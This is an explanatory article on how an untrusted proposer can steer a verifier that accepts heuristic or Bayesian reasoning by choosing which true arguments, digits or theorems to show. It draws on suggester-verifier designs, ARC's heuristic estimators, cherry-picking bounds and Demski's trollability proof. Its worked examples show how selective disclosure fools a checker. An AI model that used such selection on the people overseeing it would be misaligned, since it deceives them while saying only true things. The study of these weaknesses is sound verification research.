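# How selected true arguments can steer a verifier that does not demand proof

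## Why can a verifier without proofs be steered by true statements?

Selective argument is the practice of changing someone's beliefs by choosing which true things to show them. A proposer chooses which arguments, computations or theorems to present, and a verifier uses them to form a verdict, a probability or an estimate. Either party may be a person, an institution or a program. For example, a barrister who calls only the witnesses who help their case is a proposer, and the jury is the verifier. Even if every witness tells the truth and the jurors reason correctly, the jury may reach a conclusion that it would have reversed after hearing the witnesses who weren't called.

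Mathematics and logic are good places to study this because the verifier could in principle work everything out alone. A selection of true arguments can lead a verifier to a false belief if it settles for best guesses, but not if it accepts only proofs. This follows from the logic of best guesses, so it can happen even to a careful verifier.

### An untrusted proposer and a trusted check

Research on self-modifying agents, programs that can rewrite their own code, offers a model of a proposer whom nobody has to trust. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a suggester-verifier architecture. The agent starts with a fallback policy, which gives a default action, such as doing nothing, for each observation it might make. A clever but not fully trusted suggester looks for a better action and submits it with a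 formal proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. A small piece of code checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action; otherwise, it takes the fallback. Anyone who believes that the theorems of the proof system are true can believe that the agent does at least as well as its fallback, without knowing how the suggester works. The design closely follows Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

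Mathematicians now rely on the same division of labour. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the AI system Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Referees usually need months to check a major proof. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the organisations responsible for Lean announced by the next day that the code had passed, and that other mathematicians ran it independently through several checking programs. Confidence in the result therefore rests on the checkers and doesn't require trust in the proposer.

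Suppose the proposer is biased and submits proofs only of theorems that favour one side of a dispute. The checker still believes nothing false. Proof is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises also follows from those premises plus any others. As *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) puts it, "once a theorem is proven it stays proven." No theorem that the proposer kept back could have overturned one that the checker accepted. If the proof system is sound, the worst that selection can do is leave the checker ignorant of whatever nobody submits and let a suggester pick an action that barely beats the fallback when a far better one is available.

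### What the demand for proof costs

A verifier that demands proof has this immunity, but it can't settle most questions. Soares (2014) points out in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that only some of the safe policies an agent might install in a successor are provably safe. For example, suppose an agent wants to build a successor that uses the same proof system as itself. To approve the plan, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true, but by Gödel's and Löb's theorems, no consistent system of the usual strength can prove that about itself. The verifier therefore rejects a rewrite that most onlookers would call harmless. Fallenstein and Soares call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

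Practical designs have tended to drop the requirement for proof. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that modifies itself. It keeps Schmidhuber's name for the idea, but tests new versions on coding benchmarks instead of proving that they are better. A commentary on the system, titled *Darwin Gödel Machine*, explains that formal proofs of benefit are largely intractable for arbitrary changes to a sophisticated program.

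Pure mathematics has the same shortage. If N is one billion, roughly one in a billion integers near e^N is prime, so the obvious guess is that 1000 primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, think we can be quite confident that the count is between 500 and 2000, but proving those bounds may need a brute-force check that no computer could finish. The Riemann hypothesis does not help, because it controls the count only over intervals at least roughly as long as the square root of the numbers involved, and 1000N is far shorter.

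What counts as unprovable in practice changes over time. djbinder reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months in 2026. The twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, remains unproven. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes lie within 70 million of each other, and by 2014 other mathematicians had cut the figure to 246. It stayed there until August 2026, when Stadlmann (2026) lowered it to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes*. Days later the statistician Weijie Su announced 186, with an OpenAI model supplying key steps. In an interview with Han (2026), *Twin prime gap record cut to 186*, Su said that a proof of the conjecture was still a long way off because the method meets a structural obstacle before it reaches 2. Yet a rough argument of a few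 lines gives an answer to the conjecture and a count of the pairs.

### Arguments that defeat arguments

To reach a conclusion on such questions, a verifier has to accept reasons weaker than proof. Its conclusions are then defeasible, meaning that they are reasonable now but a further valid argument could defeat them. In *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987), the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater removes a reason's support for its conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. For example, if an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes that reason, but is not evidence that the object is some other colour.

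Three arguments are enough to show what a proposer can do with this. The claim is that Wednesday's 9:10 train left on time.

- **A.** The platform clock read 9:10 as the train pulled out.
- **B.** On Monday an inspector found that the clock was stopping and restarting at random.
- **C.** On Tuesday a technician replaced the clock's works.

All three statements are true. A supports the claim, B undercuts A, and C undercuts B.

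| Arguments shown | Reasonable verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| none | no opinion |
| A | accept |
| A and B | suspend judgement |
| A, B and C | accept |

A proposer who wants the verifier to doubt the train's punctuality shows A and B and leaves out C, the technician. Both statements are true, and the verifier is right to suspend judgement based on them. A further truth, D, is that the new works came from the same faulty batch as the old ones. Someone who knows all four facts should suspend judgement, but a proposer who wants the claim accepted can stop at C. Each added truth in a chain like this reverses the verdict, so whoever chooses where the chain stops can determine the verdict.

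Phan Minh Dung's *On the Acceptability of Arguments* (1995) generalized this pattern. It defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, ignoring the arguments' contents. Dung's most cautious procedure for deciding which arguments to accept starts with every argument that has no attacker. It then rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. When A, B and C are all present, the procedure accepts C because nothing attacks it, rejects B, and then accepts A. If C is removed, it accepts B and rejects A.

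Neither run contains an error. The procedure correctly works out what to accept from a given graph of attacks, but the proposer built that graph. This cannot happen with proof because proof is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

### Guessing at mathematics

The verifier often wants a number rather than a yes or no. This may be a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, or an estimate of some quantity. In mathematics, someone can be uncertain even when they have all the information they need. Anyone who understands square roots has enough information to determine the sixth decimal digit of √101, but until they calculate it, a sensible credence is one tenth for each possible digit. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that already follow from, or contradict, what one accepts, because one has not done the working out.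 A short calculation shows that the square of 10.049875 is below 101 and the square of 10.049876 is above it, so the digit is 5.

When nobody can finish a computation, there may still be a heuristic argument, which proceeds step by step to a best guess, not a guarantee. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, trace a wide range of such arguments to one default. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the estimate for the average of their product is the product of their averages. Likewise, the estimated probability that two events both happen is the product of their probabilities. This presumption of independence holds until someone gives an argument that the two are related, and then the estimate has to change. In the paper's examples, all the remaining steps are valid deductions, not extrapolations from counted cases.

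The rough argument about twin primes starts from the prime number theorem, which implies that a random integer up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both hold. That predicts about N/(ln N)² twin pairs below N, which grows without limit as N grows. Presuming independence again, this time between different pairs, gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1.

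But x and x + 2 are related, and the known relations change the estimate. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number of its size and so doubles the estimate. Divisibility by odd primes lowers the estimate. For an odd prime p, the chance that p divides neither x nor x + 2 is 1 − 2/p, whereas independence would make it (1 − 1/p)², which is a little larger. Accounting for divisibility by 3 therefore multiplies the estimate by 3/4, by 5 multiplies it by 15/16, and by 7 multiplies it by 35/36. All the odd primes together contribute a factor of about 0.660. Combined with the doubling, this gives 1.32 × N/(ln N)², around 30 per cent above the first guess. The corrected figure appears to agree with actual counts, although nobody has proved that no further correction is needed. A verifier told only about even numbers would estimate 2N/(ln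 N)², which is further from the corrected figure than its first guess was.

Until someone mentions parity, the calculation for pairs of the form (x, x + 1) is identical to the one for twin primes. It gives the same estimate, N/(ln N)², and the same probability of 1 that there are infinitely many prime pairs. In fact there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Including parity, which doubled the estimate for twin primes, reduces this one to zero.

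The probability of 1 did not reflect this danger, and Christiano and colleagues explain why. A heuristic estimate can be wrong by chance. For example, the method predicts about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several would not be surprising. An estimate can also be wrong because nobody has noticed a correlation. The method's probabilities account only for chance. A verifier can therefore properly arrive at a credence of 1, but that number doesn't measure how far an argument it has not heard might move it.

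The method is still too useful to abandon. For example, it can estimate the probability that some 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into a 256-bit string, produces all zeros. If the output bits behave as independent coin flips, the probability is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. No feasible search could settle the question. Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, which had 105 pages at the time, and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they would themselves find convincing for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn readers not to take the figure too seriously, which is fair because they judged their own arguments and had no formal test for a spurious one.

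### What a heuristic estimator should and should not respond to

A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy, as an efficient algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and returns a best guess at X, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It always returns a number, even when the set is empty. It takes a set of arguments because no single argument is conclusive. If Alice has a reason to think a claim true and Bob has a reason to think it false, the estimator has to combine the two reasons.

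The verifier does not search for arguments of its own. Christiano and colleagues stress in their 2024 paper that the output is only as sophisticated as the arguments supplied. The proposer has power over the estimate because it supplies all the arguments on which the estimate rests.

Nobody has yet written down a satisfactory general estimator, so the 2022 paper instead lists properties that a good one should have:

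- **Constants.** The estimate of a fixed number c is c, whatever the arguments.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y, given the same arguments.
- **Respect for proofs.** Any proof that X ≥ 0 has a counterpart among the arguments, and if the set contains that counterpart the estimate of X is never negative, whatever else the set contains.
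- **Indifference to irrelevant arguments.** Adding an argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X alone.
- **Indifference to repetition and order.** Two lists that contain the same arguments give the same estimate, even if one list repeats or rearranges them.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument in the set gives a reason to think X and Y related, the estimate of XY is the product of the separate estimates.

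The conditions about irrelevance and independence are informal because "irrelevant" and "a reason to think" are not precisely defined here. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions.

Several of the conditions also defend against a proposer. Linearity prevents a proposer from gaining by splitting a question into parts. A deliberately bad estimator from the same paper violates linearity by returning the midpoint of the best proved lower and upper bounds on a quantity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so tangled that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so their sum is 1. The midpoint rule assigns ½ to each product, for a total of 2. A proposer could therefore get a total of 1 or 2 from this estimator by choosing whether to ask about the sum or its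 parts.

Respect for proofs preserves some monotonicity in a defeasible system, because once the set contains a proved bound, no number of heuristic arguments can push the estimate past it. Indifference to irrelevant arguments makes padding useless, and indifference to repetition means that an argument stated ten times counts once. The repetition condition covers exact repeats, but a proposer could reword an argument or offer several that overlap heavily. A good estimator should give a reworded argument no additional weight, though no condition on the list, as written, clearly requires this.

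None of the six conditions limits how far the estimate may move when a proposer withholds a relevant argument. Each condition either constrains the estimate for a given set of arguments or compares sets that differ only by something that has no effect. An estimator could satisfy all six and still return 2N/(ln N)² to a verifier that has seen only the argument about even numbers, because that is the right answer on that evidence. Respect for proofs does not protect the verifier if the proposer leaves out the decisive proof. A proposer who gains nothing from the order of the arguments can also still choose when to stop presenting them. This choice matters again for Bayesian reasoners who learn theorems one at a time.

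The gap would close if each added argument left the estimate at least as close to the true value as before. Christiano and colleagues call this property monotonic improvement, and they deliberately leave it off the list because they do not expect any estimator, however good, to have it. Valid arguments can, by bad luck, move even an ideal reasoner's estimate away from the truth. For example, a proof that one term of a sum is positive may raise the estimate when the unexamined terms happen to be negative. They add that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them.

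## How far can selected computations move an estimate?

In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues use three unknown numbers to show how a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Each number, A, B and C, is either +1 or −1. An estimator with no reason to favour either sign estimates each number as 0, and so estimates A + B + C as 0. Someone then proves that A is 1, and the estimate rises to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2 even though the estimator was right to respond to the proof.

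How often this happens depends on how people choose what to compute. Suppose the three signs behave like fair coin flips and someone computes A without knowing anything about B or C. The estimate gets worse only if B and C both have the opposite sign to A, which happens one time in four. It improves in the other three. Across all cases, the average squared error falls from 3 to 2, so computing a term blindly is still worth doing.

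A proposer who knows all three values can do more harm. Unless all three have the same sign, at least one has the opposite sign to the sum, and the proposer can prove such a value and stop. The signs differ in six of the eight combinations, so a hostile choice makes the estimate worse three times in four. Errors from bad luck also average out over many questions, but a hostile proposer can pick a misleading value whenever there is one.

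### The digits of twenty square roots

The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues has a longer sum, Y, which adds the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a root, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof of one digit replaces its 4.5 with the actual value. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90.

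The digits in order are 5, 4, 1, 9, 0, 0, 0, 4, 6, 8, 3, 5, 5, 8, 5, 9, 3, 0, 2 and 1. They add up to 78.

If a proposer proves them in that order, the estimate drops to 77 after eight proofs, climbs back to 90 after sixteen, and ends at 78. Nine of the twenty proofs move it further from the truth. This is only bad luck, because the proposer fixed the order before knowing any of the digits.

The paper takes the digits only in order, so the selections below are this reference's own calculation.

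| Digits proved | Proofs | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 90 | +12 |
| 9, 9 and 8 | 3 | 102.5 | +24.5 |
| every digit of 5 or more | 9 | 109.5 | +31.5 |
| every digit of 4 or less | 11 | 58.5 | −19.5 |
| all of them | 20 | 78 | 0 |

The nine high digits add up to 60, and the eleven unproved ones contribute 11 × 4.5 = 49.5, which gives 109.5. The eleven low digits add up to 18, and the nine unproved ones contribute 9 × 4.5 = 40.5, which gives 58.5. Both selections contain only correctly proved statements, but the same estimator gives answers that differ by 51.

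The proposer may not need such a large shift. Suppose the verifier accepts some proposal if its estimate of Y is at least 100. The true value is 22 short of that, but three proofs are enough for acceptance. The proposer proves the 9s for √104 and √116 and the 8 for √110, which raises the estimate to 26 + 17 × 4.5 = 102.5. Two proofs would not be enough, because the two 9s alone raise it to just 99. Only 5 of the 1,140 possible trios bring the estimate to 100 or more, so three of the twenty roots drawn at random would be very unlikely to do so.

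All of the error comes from what the proposer leaves out. The estimator uses the true value of every digit it has seen and 4.5 for every digit it has not. When the proposer withholds the eleven low digits, the estimator puts their sum at 49.5 instead of 18, an error of 31.5. Checking the nine proofs more carefully would not reduce this error.

### Telling selection from luck

Christiano and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which a person revises degrees of belief by the rules of probability. A Bayesian's best forecast of their own future estimate is their current estimate, which probability theorists call the martingale property. If they expected new information to raise the estimate, they should have raised it already.

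For heuristic estimators, the paper proposes a matching condition called iterated estimation. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is part of that set, then

Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

In words, an estimator that has seen only Π′ should expect the rest of Π to leave its estimate unchanged on average. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where research on heuristic estimators began, gives an example in its summary of the paper. An estimator that has seen the digit of √101 and estimates 90.5 should expect its estimate to average 90.5 after it sees the digit of √102. The actual digit lowers the estimate to 90, but the estimator could not have predicted the direction of the change.

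The condition applies to arguments that someone names before knowing what they contain, such as "the digit of √102", but not to "whichever digit the proposer likes best". The highest of twenty random digits averages about 8.9, so a proposer who always shows the highest one raises the estimate from 90 to about 94.4 on average. Anyone who knows the proposer's habit can predict that rise before seeing the digit and, by the martingale reasoning, should discount it.

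A heuristic estimator cannot discount arguments for having been selected, because it receives no record of how the proposer found or chose them. A 9 that turned up by chance therefore moves its estimate as much as a 9 that the proposer searched for. Christiano and colleagues accept this limit and note that a verifier who wanted robust answers would also need beliefs about how the arguments were selected.

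### Longer sums

With only twenty digits, selection moved the estimate by an amount that could occasionally occur by chance, but in longer sums it can move the estimate much further than chance could. The appendix on cherry-picking in the 2022 paper considers quantities of the form X = Σ αₓ f(x), where the weights αₓ are known and the values f(x) are not. It assumes that the estimator starts with no evidence about whether f(x) is positive or negative, treats different values as uncorrelated, and updates its estimate of a value only when an argument computes that value. The estimate of X is then the sum of the terms that the proposer has shown.

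If the signs behave like coin flips, a sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1, has a standard deviation of 100, so it usually lies within one or two hundred of zero. A proposer who shows only the positive terms moves the verifier's estimate from zero to about 5,000, or 50 standard deviations. The verifier would have been far more accurate if it had ignored the proposer and kept its estimate at zero.

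In general, suppose a sum has standard deviation ε and consists of N terms of equal size. Each term then has size ε/√N. About half of them are positive, and these add up to (N/2) × (ε/√N), or ε√N/2. Christiano and colleagues therefore put the error from selected arguments on the order of ε√N, whereas an estimator given no arguments is typically wrong by about ε. With a hundred times as many terms, the error from selection becomes ten times larger relative to the error without arguments.

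In a sum of a million such terms, a proposer can shift the estimate by one standard deviation by showing 1,000 positive terms, and by ten standard deviations by showing 10,000. To find them, the proposer has to compute only about twice as many terms as it shows.

The verifier, on the other hand, has to see nearly all the terms before it is safe. Suppose it has seen all but r of the million terms. The proposer can still show it the positive half of the remainder, which moves the estimate by r/2,000 standard deviations. To keep that below one standard deviation, r must be under 2,000, so the verifier must have seen 99.8 per cent of the terms, by which point it has nearly worked out the answer itself.

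The estimator's one real defence is that it does not extrapolate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains how this differs from extrapolating, using a sum of the same form. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) over all whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, about a billion. One method extrapolates by computing λ at m random points and reporting the average of those values. The other starts from zero, adds up the m computed values and divides by 2³⁰ instead of m, so it assumes nothing about the points it has not examined.

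ARC picks the points at random or takes the first m. Suppose instead that a proposer picks 1,000 points at which λ is +1. A verifier using the sampling method generalizes from these examples, so it estimates an average of 1, the highest possible value. The alternative method counts each example only as itself, so the selection barely moves its estimate, which is less than one millionth.

That protection weakens as the selection grows. If the proposer could show all the numbers with an even count of prime factors, the second method would return about one half. The true average is close to zero, since λ is +1 about half the time, which ARC notes can be proved with somewhat advanced techniques. ARC warns that this kind of estimator "could have terrible performance" if its assumptions of zero average and independence fail. Selection can also cause terrible performance, even when both assumptions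 are reasonable.

### An estimate that never settles

In a finite sum the proposer eventually runs out of terms. One might therefore hope that any verifier who keeps listening will end up with the right answer, and that later selections will then do no harm. Christiano and colleagues show that this hope fails for some infinite sums. Their example is

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …,

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 and s is a fixed number between ½ and 1.

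If the signs in this series behave like independent coin flips, the variance of X is the sum of 1/x²ˢ over all x. This sum is finite because 2s is greater than 1, so the series almost surely has a finite value. But the positive terms alone add up, on average, to half the sum of 1/xˢ, which is infinite because s is less than 1. The same holds for the negative terms, so the series has a finite value only because two infinite amounts cancel.

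A proposer can keep the terms from cancelling by choosing which ones to show. However many terms the verifier has seen, the remaining positive terms still add up to infinity, so the proposer can raise the estimate above any number by showing enough of them. It can then bring the estimate below any number with negative terms, and go on reversing it forever. Bernhard Riemann proved a closely related theorem in the nineteenth century. If a series converges only because its positive and negative terms cancel, one can make it add up to any number by rearranging its terms. The proposer doesn't have to include every term, as Riemann's rearrangement does, so it can stop when the estimate suits it.

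With s = ⅔, for example, the standard deviation of X is about 1.9. The first thousand positive terms, which lie roughly among the first 2,000 terms, add up to about 17.7. These thousand true computations therefore move the estimate more than nine standard deviations from zero.

The same method works on credences. Suppose X is positive. After seeing enough negative terms, the verifier will still give the claim that X is positive a credence close to 0, and no argument presented earlier can prevent this. Christiano and colleagues conclude that even an ideal estimator can't guarantee that every true statement has an argument that will keep its credence well above 0, whatever a proposer adds later. They hope for a weaker guarantee, that after any set of arguments against a true statement, some further argument would bring its credence back up.

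### Why a proved bound does not help

The value of that series could in principle be any size, which might explain why the estimate doesn't settle. An estimator that respects proofs must keep its estimate within any proved bound. Christiano and colleagues built another example to test whether such a bound would also make the estimate settle.

They take the series with exponent ⅔ and clip it. Let σ be the function that leaves any number between −1 and 1 alone, turns anything larger into 1, and turns anything smaller into −1. Then

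X = infₙ sup_{N>n} σ( f(1)/1^⅔ + f(2)/2^⅔ + … + f(N)/N^⅔ ).

The "inf" and "sup" give X a definite value even if the running totals never converge. If the totals do converge, X is their limit, clipped. In both cases, it is easy to prove that X lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose the proposer shows negative terms until they add up to less than −100. For X to be above −1, the unseen terms would have to add up to more than 99. Given the estimator's information, their variance is at most about 3.6. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how often a random quantity is far from its average, therefore puts the probability of this below 3.6/99², or about 0.04 per cent. Christiano and colleagues also allow for every later running total and still get less than 1 per cent. A sensible estimator must therefore give an estimate very close to −1.

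The proposer then shows positive terms until the total passes +100, and by the same reasoning the estimate must go to nearly +1. The proved bound keeps the estimate between −1 and 1, but the proposer can keep moving it from one end of that range to the other indefinitely, whatever the true value of X is.

The estimator goes wrong because it still treats the unseen terms as coin flips. If the proposer has shown all the negative terms up to some point, every unseen term up to that point is positive. These unseen terms sum to about +100, which would almost exactly cancel the selected terms.

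The paper does not count how many terms the proposer needs, but we can make a rough estimate. The sizes of the first M terms add up to about 3M^⅓ − 2.45, with about half coming from the positive terms and half from the negative ones. To collect terms of one sign whose sizes add up to 100, the proposer has to go through roughly the first 300,000 terms and show about 150,000 of them. Moving the estimate to the other end then requires showing about 1.2 million more, and the next reversal requires nearly 4 million. The proposer can keep reversing the estimate indefinitely, but each reversal takes more terms than the last.

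The figure of 100 leaves an enormous margin, however, and a proposer could manage with much less.

| Selected terms add up to | Terms shown | Taken from about the first |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 120 | 230 |
| 20 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 300,000 |

If the shown terms add up to −8, the unseen terms would have to sum to more than +7 for X to exceed −1. That sum has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the estimator would give this a probability well below one in a thousand. About 120 true computations are therefore enough to make the estimator assign near-certainty to a value that may be wrong.

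This version also works with a finite series. If the series stops after a million terms, a laptop could compute X in a moment, but a verifier that sees only the 120 chosen terms will still estimate X to be almost exactly −1.

A proved bound can sometimes at least reveal that an estimate leaves something out. Another appendix to the 2022 paper considers quantities y₁, y₂ and so on, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 between neighbours. Suppose a verifier is estimating the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ and has seen only the five variances and the covariances between neighbours. If it treats the other covariances as zero, it gets 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2. A variance cannot be negative, so the omitted covariances cannot all be zero.

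The verifier still has to decide what to answer. It could raise the estimate to 0, but that would assume that the unseen terms exactly cancel the seen ones, and Christiano and colleagues object that it throws information away. They prefer to fill in the missing covariances with powers of 0.9, so that, for example, quantities two places apart get 0.81 and those three places apart get 0.729. The estimate is then about 1.06, which is at least possible. In 2022 they did not know whether this repair would generalize. It also doesn't help with the clipped series, where the selected terms never push the estimate outside the proved range, so the verifier has no sign that anything is wrong.

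### Are only badly behaved quantities at risk?

Christiano and colleagues do not think these examples defeat the idea of a heuristic estimator, because its output can still be a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. They tentatively think the failures are confined to "poorly behaved" quantities. They suspect some analogue of absolute convergence would make an estimate settle, but they don't know how to define it. They find it disappointing that a proved bound isn't enough to do this.

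A series converges absolutely if the sizes of its terms, ignoring their signs, have a finite total. Absolute convergence would limit how far selected terms can move the estimate. If the exponent ⅔ is replaced with 2, for example, the terms are ±1, ±1/4, ±1/9 and so on, and the sizes of all the terms after the first hundred add up to less than 0.01. Once someone has shown the verifier the first hundred terms, no selection from the rest can move the estimate by more than that. A proposer can still mislead the verifier at the start, but not by much after an honest argument of modest length.

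The project depends on such arguments existing. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator for which every intuitively sound heuristic argument has a formal version π that, once in the set, keeps the estimate close to the right value, even if an adversary supplies all the other arguments. They say that if a subtler form of cherry-picking affected arbitrary quantities, this goal would be impossible, which would "call into question the entire project".

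Finite sums make the reply less comforting. Every finite sum converges absolutely, including the sum of a million terms of ±1, where selection can produce an error of 500 standard deviations. Absolute convergence in its ordinary sense therefore can't distinguish the safe quantities. A useful definition would have to be a matter of degree, and the obvious measure is the ratio of the total size of the terms to the standard deviation of their sum. That ratio is about 1.6 for the series with exponent 2 and 1,000 for a million terms of equal size. Long sums of similar items aren't strange or badly behaved in the everyday sense, so if the label covers them, it covers many ordinary questions.

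Some of the questions that interest Christiano and colleagues are safer, because a proposer cannot show enough terms to move the estimate much. One example is the number of twin prime pairs below 2²⁵⁶. The heuristic count is about 5 × 10⁷², and each pair that a proposer exhibits adds about one to the estimate. Moving the estimate by 1 per cent would take around 5 × 10⁷⁰ pairs, far more than anyone could write down.

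SHA-256, the scrambling function from the earlier example, offers similar protection. A proposer can lower the estimated probability that some input produces all zeros by running the function on one input and showing that the output is something else. This changes the estimate by roughly 2⁻²⁵⁶. Christiano and colleagues consider adjustments of that size easy to produce, but think one of 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis. Finding an input that does produce all zeros would raise the estimate to 1, but nobody knows how to find one.

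The danger from term-by-term selection therefore depends on the length of the sum. If the sum is very short, the verifier can check all of it, and if it is astronomically long, the proposer can't show enough terms to move the estimate much. The vulnerable sums are those in between, where the proposer can sort through thousands or millions of terms and the verifier can't. The longest sums may not be safe, though, if one compact argument can settle a vast block of favourable terms at once. None of the appendix's examples uses such an argument, but Christiano and colleagues have no proof that none exists.

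Their 2024 paper still lists cherry-picked arguments as an unsolved problem. They ask what an estimator should return if an argument computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. The estimator might return the sum of the positive terms, in which case something else has to judge the argument as poor, or it might have to detect the selection itself. The paper does not choose between these answers.

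ARC has since changed its approach in a way that partly avoids the problem. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC says it aims to beat random sampling at understanding neural networks' outputs. Some of the later work deals with randomly generated problems. For instance, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods for estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has. These methods need no explanation of the particular formula, so there is no proposer to make a selection.

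Structured quantities, such as the behaviour of a trained network, still require an explanation. A researcher who had returned to ARC described the new plan in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*. The aim is to learn one large explanation of a network during its training and use it to answer typical questions about that network. Nobody picks the explanation for a particular question, so nobody can pick it to push that question's answer up or down. However, the comment allows that a very specific question may need additional advice, about as long as the question itself. Someone or something would have to choose that advice for that question.

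## Can true theorems, shown in a chosen order, steer a Bayesian?

The estimators discussed so far fill each gap with a default, such as 4.5 for an unseen digit. A Bayesian verifier has a credence for every statement and every combination of statements, and it revises all of them together when it learns something. Abram Demski (2016) proved in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that a proposer can still steer such a verifier if a program can calculate its credences. The proposer can push the verifier's credence in an unsettled statement as close to 0 or 1 as the proposer likes by announcing only theorems. Demski calls such a verifier trollable.

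### The verifier's beliefs

Demski's verifier has beliefs about Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic can express statements about primes, digits or what a computer program will do. A statement is a theorem if it can be proved from the axioms, and refutable if its negation can be. Gödel showed that if the axioms are consistent, some statements are neither, and these are called undecidable.

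The result needs three assumptions about the verifier's credences:

- **Computability.** Some program takes any statement and returns the verifier's credence in it.
- **Propositional coherence.** The credences respect the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". For example, the credences in s and not-s add up to 1, and two statements that this logic makes equivalent get the same credence.
- **Weak non-dogmatism.** The verifier never gives a theorem a credence of 0. If it did, it could not update on that theorem later, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

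These are modest demands. No computable assignment can meet the stronger demand of credence 1 in every theorem and 0 in every refutable statement, for a reason that Demski's proof also uses.

### No program separates theorems from refutable statements

A program can list all the theorems by generating every possible proof in turn. To classify a statement, it could wait until either the statement or its negation appears on the list. If the statement is undecidable, though, the program will wait forever.

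The task remains impossible even if the program may give either answer to undecidable statements. No program that always halts with an answer can give "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable statement. Logicians therefore call the set of theorems and the set of refutable statements recursively inseparable.

Scott Aaronson's *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* contains a short argument for the central step. Suppose a program G can predict whether any other program will accept or reject its input. If the program would run forever, G may give either answer, but it must give one. G could then be used to write a program Q that takes the code of any program M, uses G to predict what M would do with its own code, and does the opposite. Q always stops, so G must correctly predict what Q does when given its own code. But Q does the opposite of what G predicts, so G cannot exist.

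The same argument applies to arithmetic. If M accepts its input, this is provable in Peano arithmetic by a proof that follows the steps of the run. If M rejects, a proof of the same kind shows that M does not accept. A program that separated theorems from refutable statements could therefore do what G does by classifying the statement "M accepts".

### Halving the odds

Let x be any statement to which the verifier gives a credence strictly between 0 and 1, and let P(t | x) be its credence in a statement t, assuming x is true. Demski's Theorem 3, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, is the simplest proof that a proposer can move the verifier's credence in x.

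1. **Some theorem t has P(t | x) of at most ½.** Suppose instead that every theorem scored above ½. The negation of a refutable statement is a theorem, so every refutable statement would score below ½. The rule "answer yes if the score is above ½" would then separate theorems from refutable statements, which no program can do.
2. **The proposer announces "x implies t".** This is itself a theorem, because t has a proof and so follows from any assumption at all.
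3. **The verifier updates.** The announcement rules out only the case in which x is true and t is false. If x is false, "x implies t" holds automatically, so the verifier keeps all the probability it had given to not-x. It keeps only the fraction P(t | x) of the probability it had given to x.
4. **The proposer repeats the trick.** The revised credences still satisfy all three assumptions, so there is another theorem that scores at most ½ given x.

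In symbols, the new odds of x are

P(x and t) / P(not-x) = P(t | x) × P(x) / P(not-x),

which is at most half the old odds. If the program returns credences only to some chosen accuracy, the ½ has to become a number very slightly above ½, which makes no practical difference.

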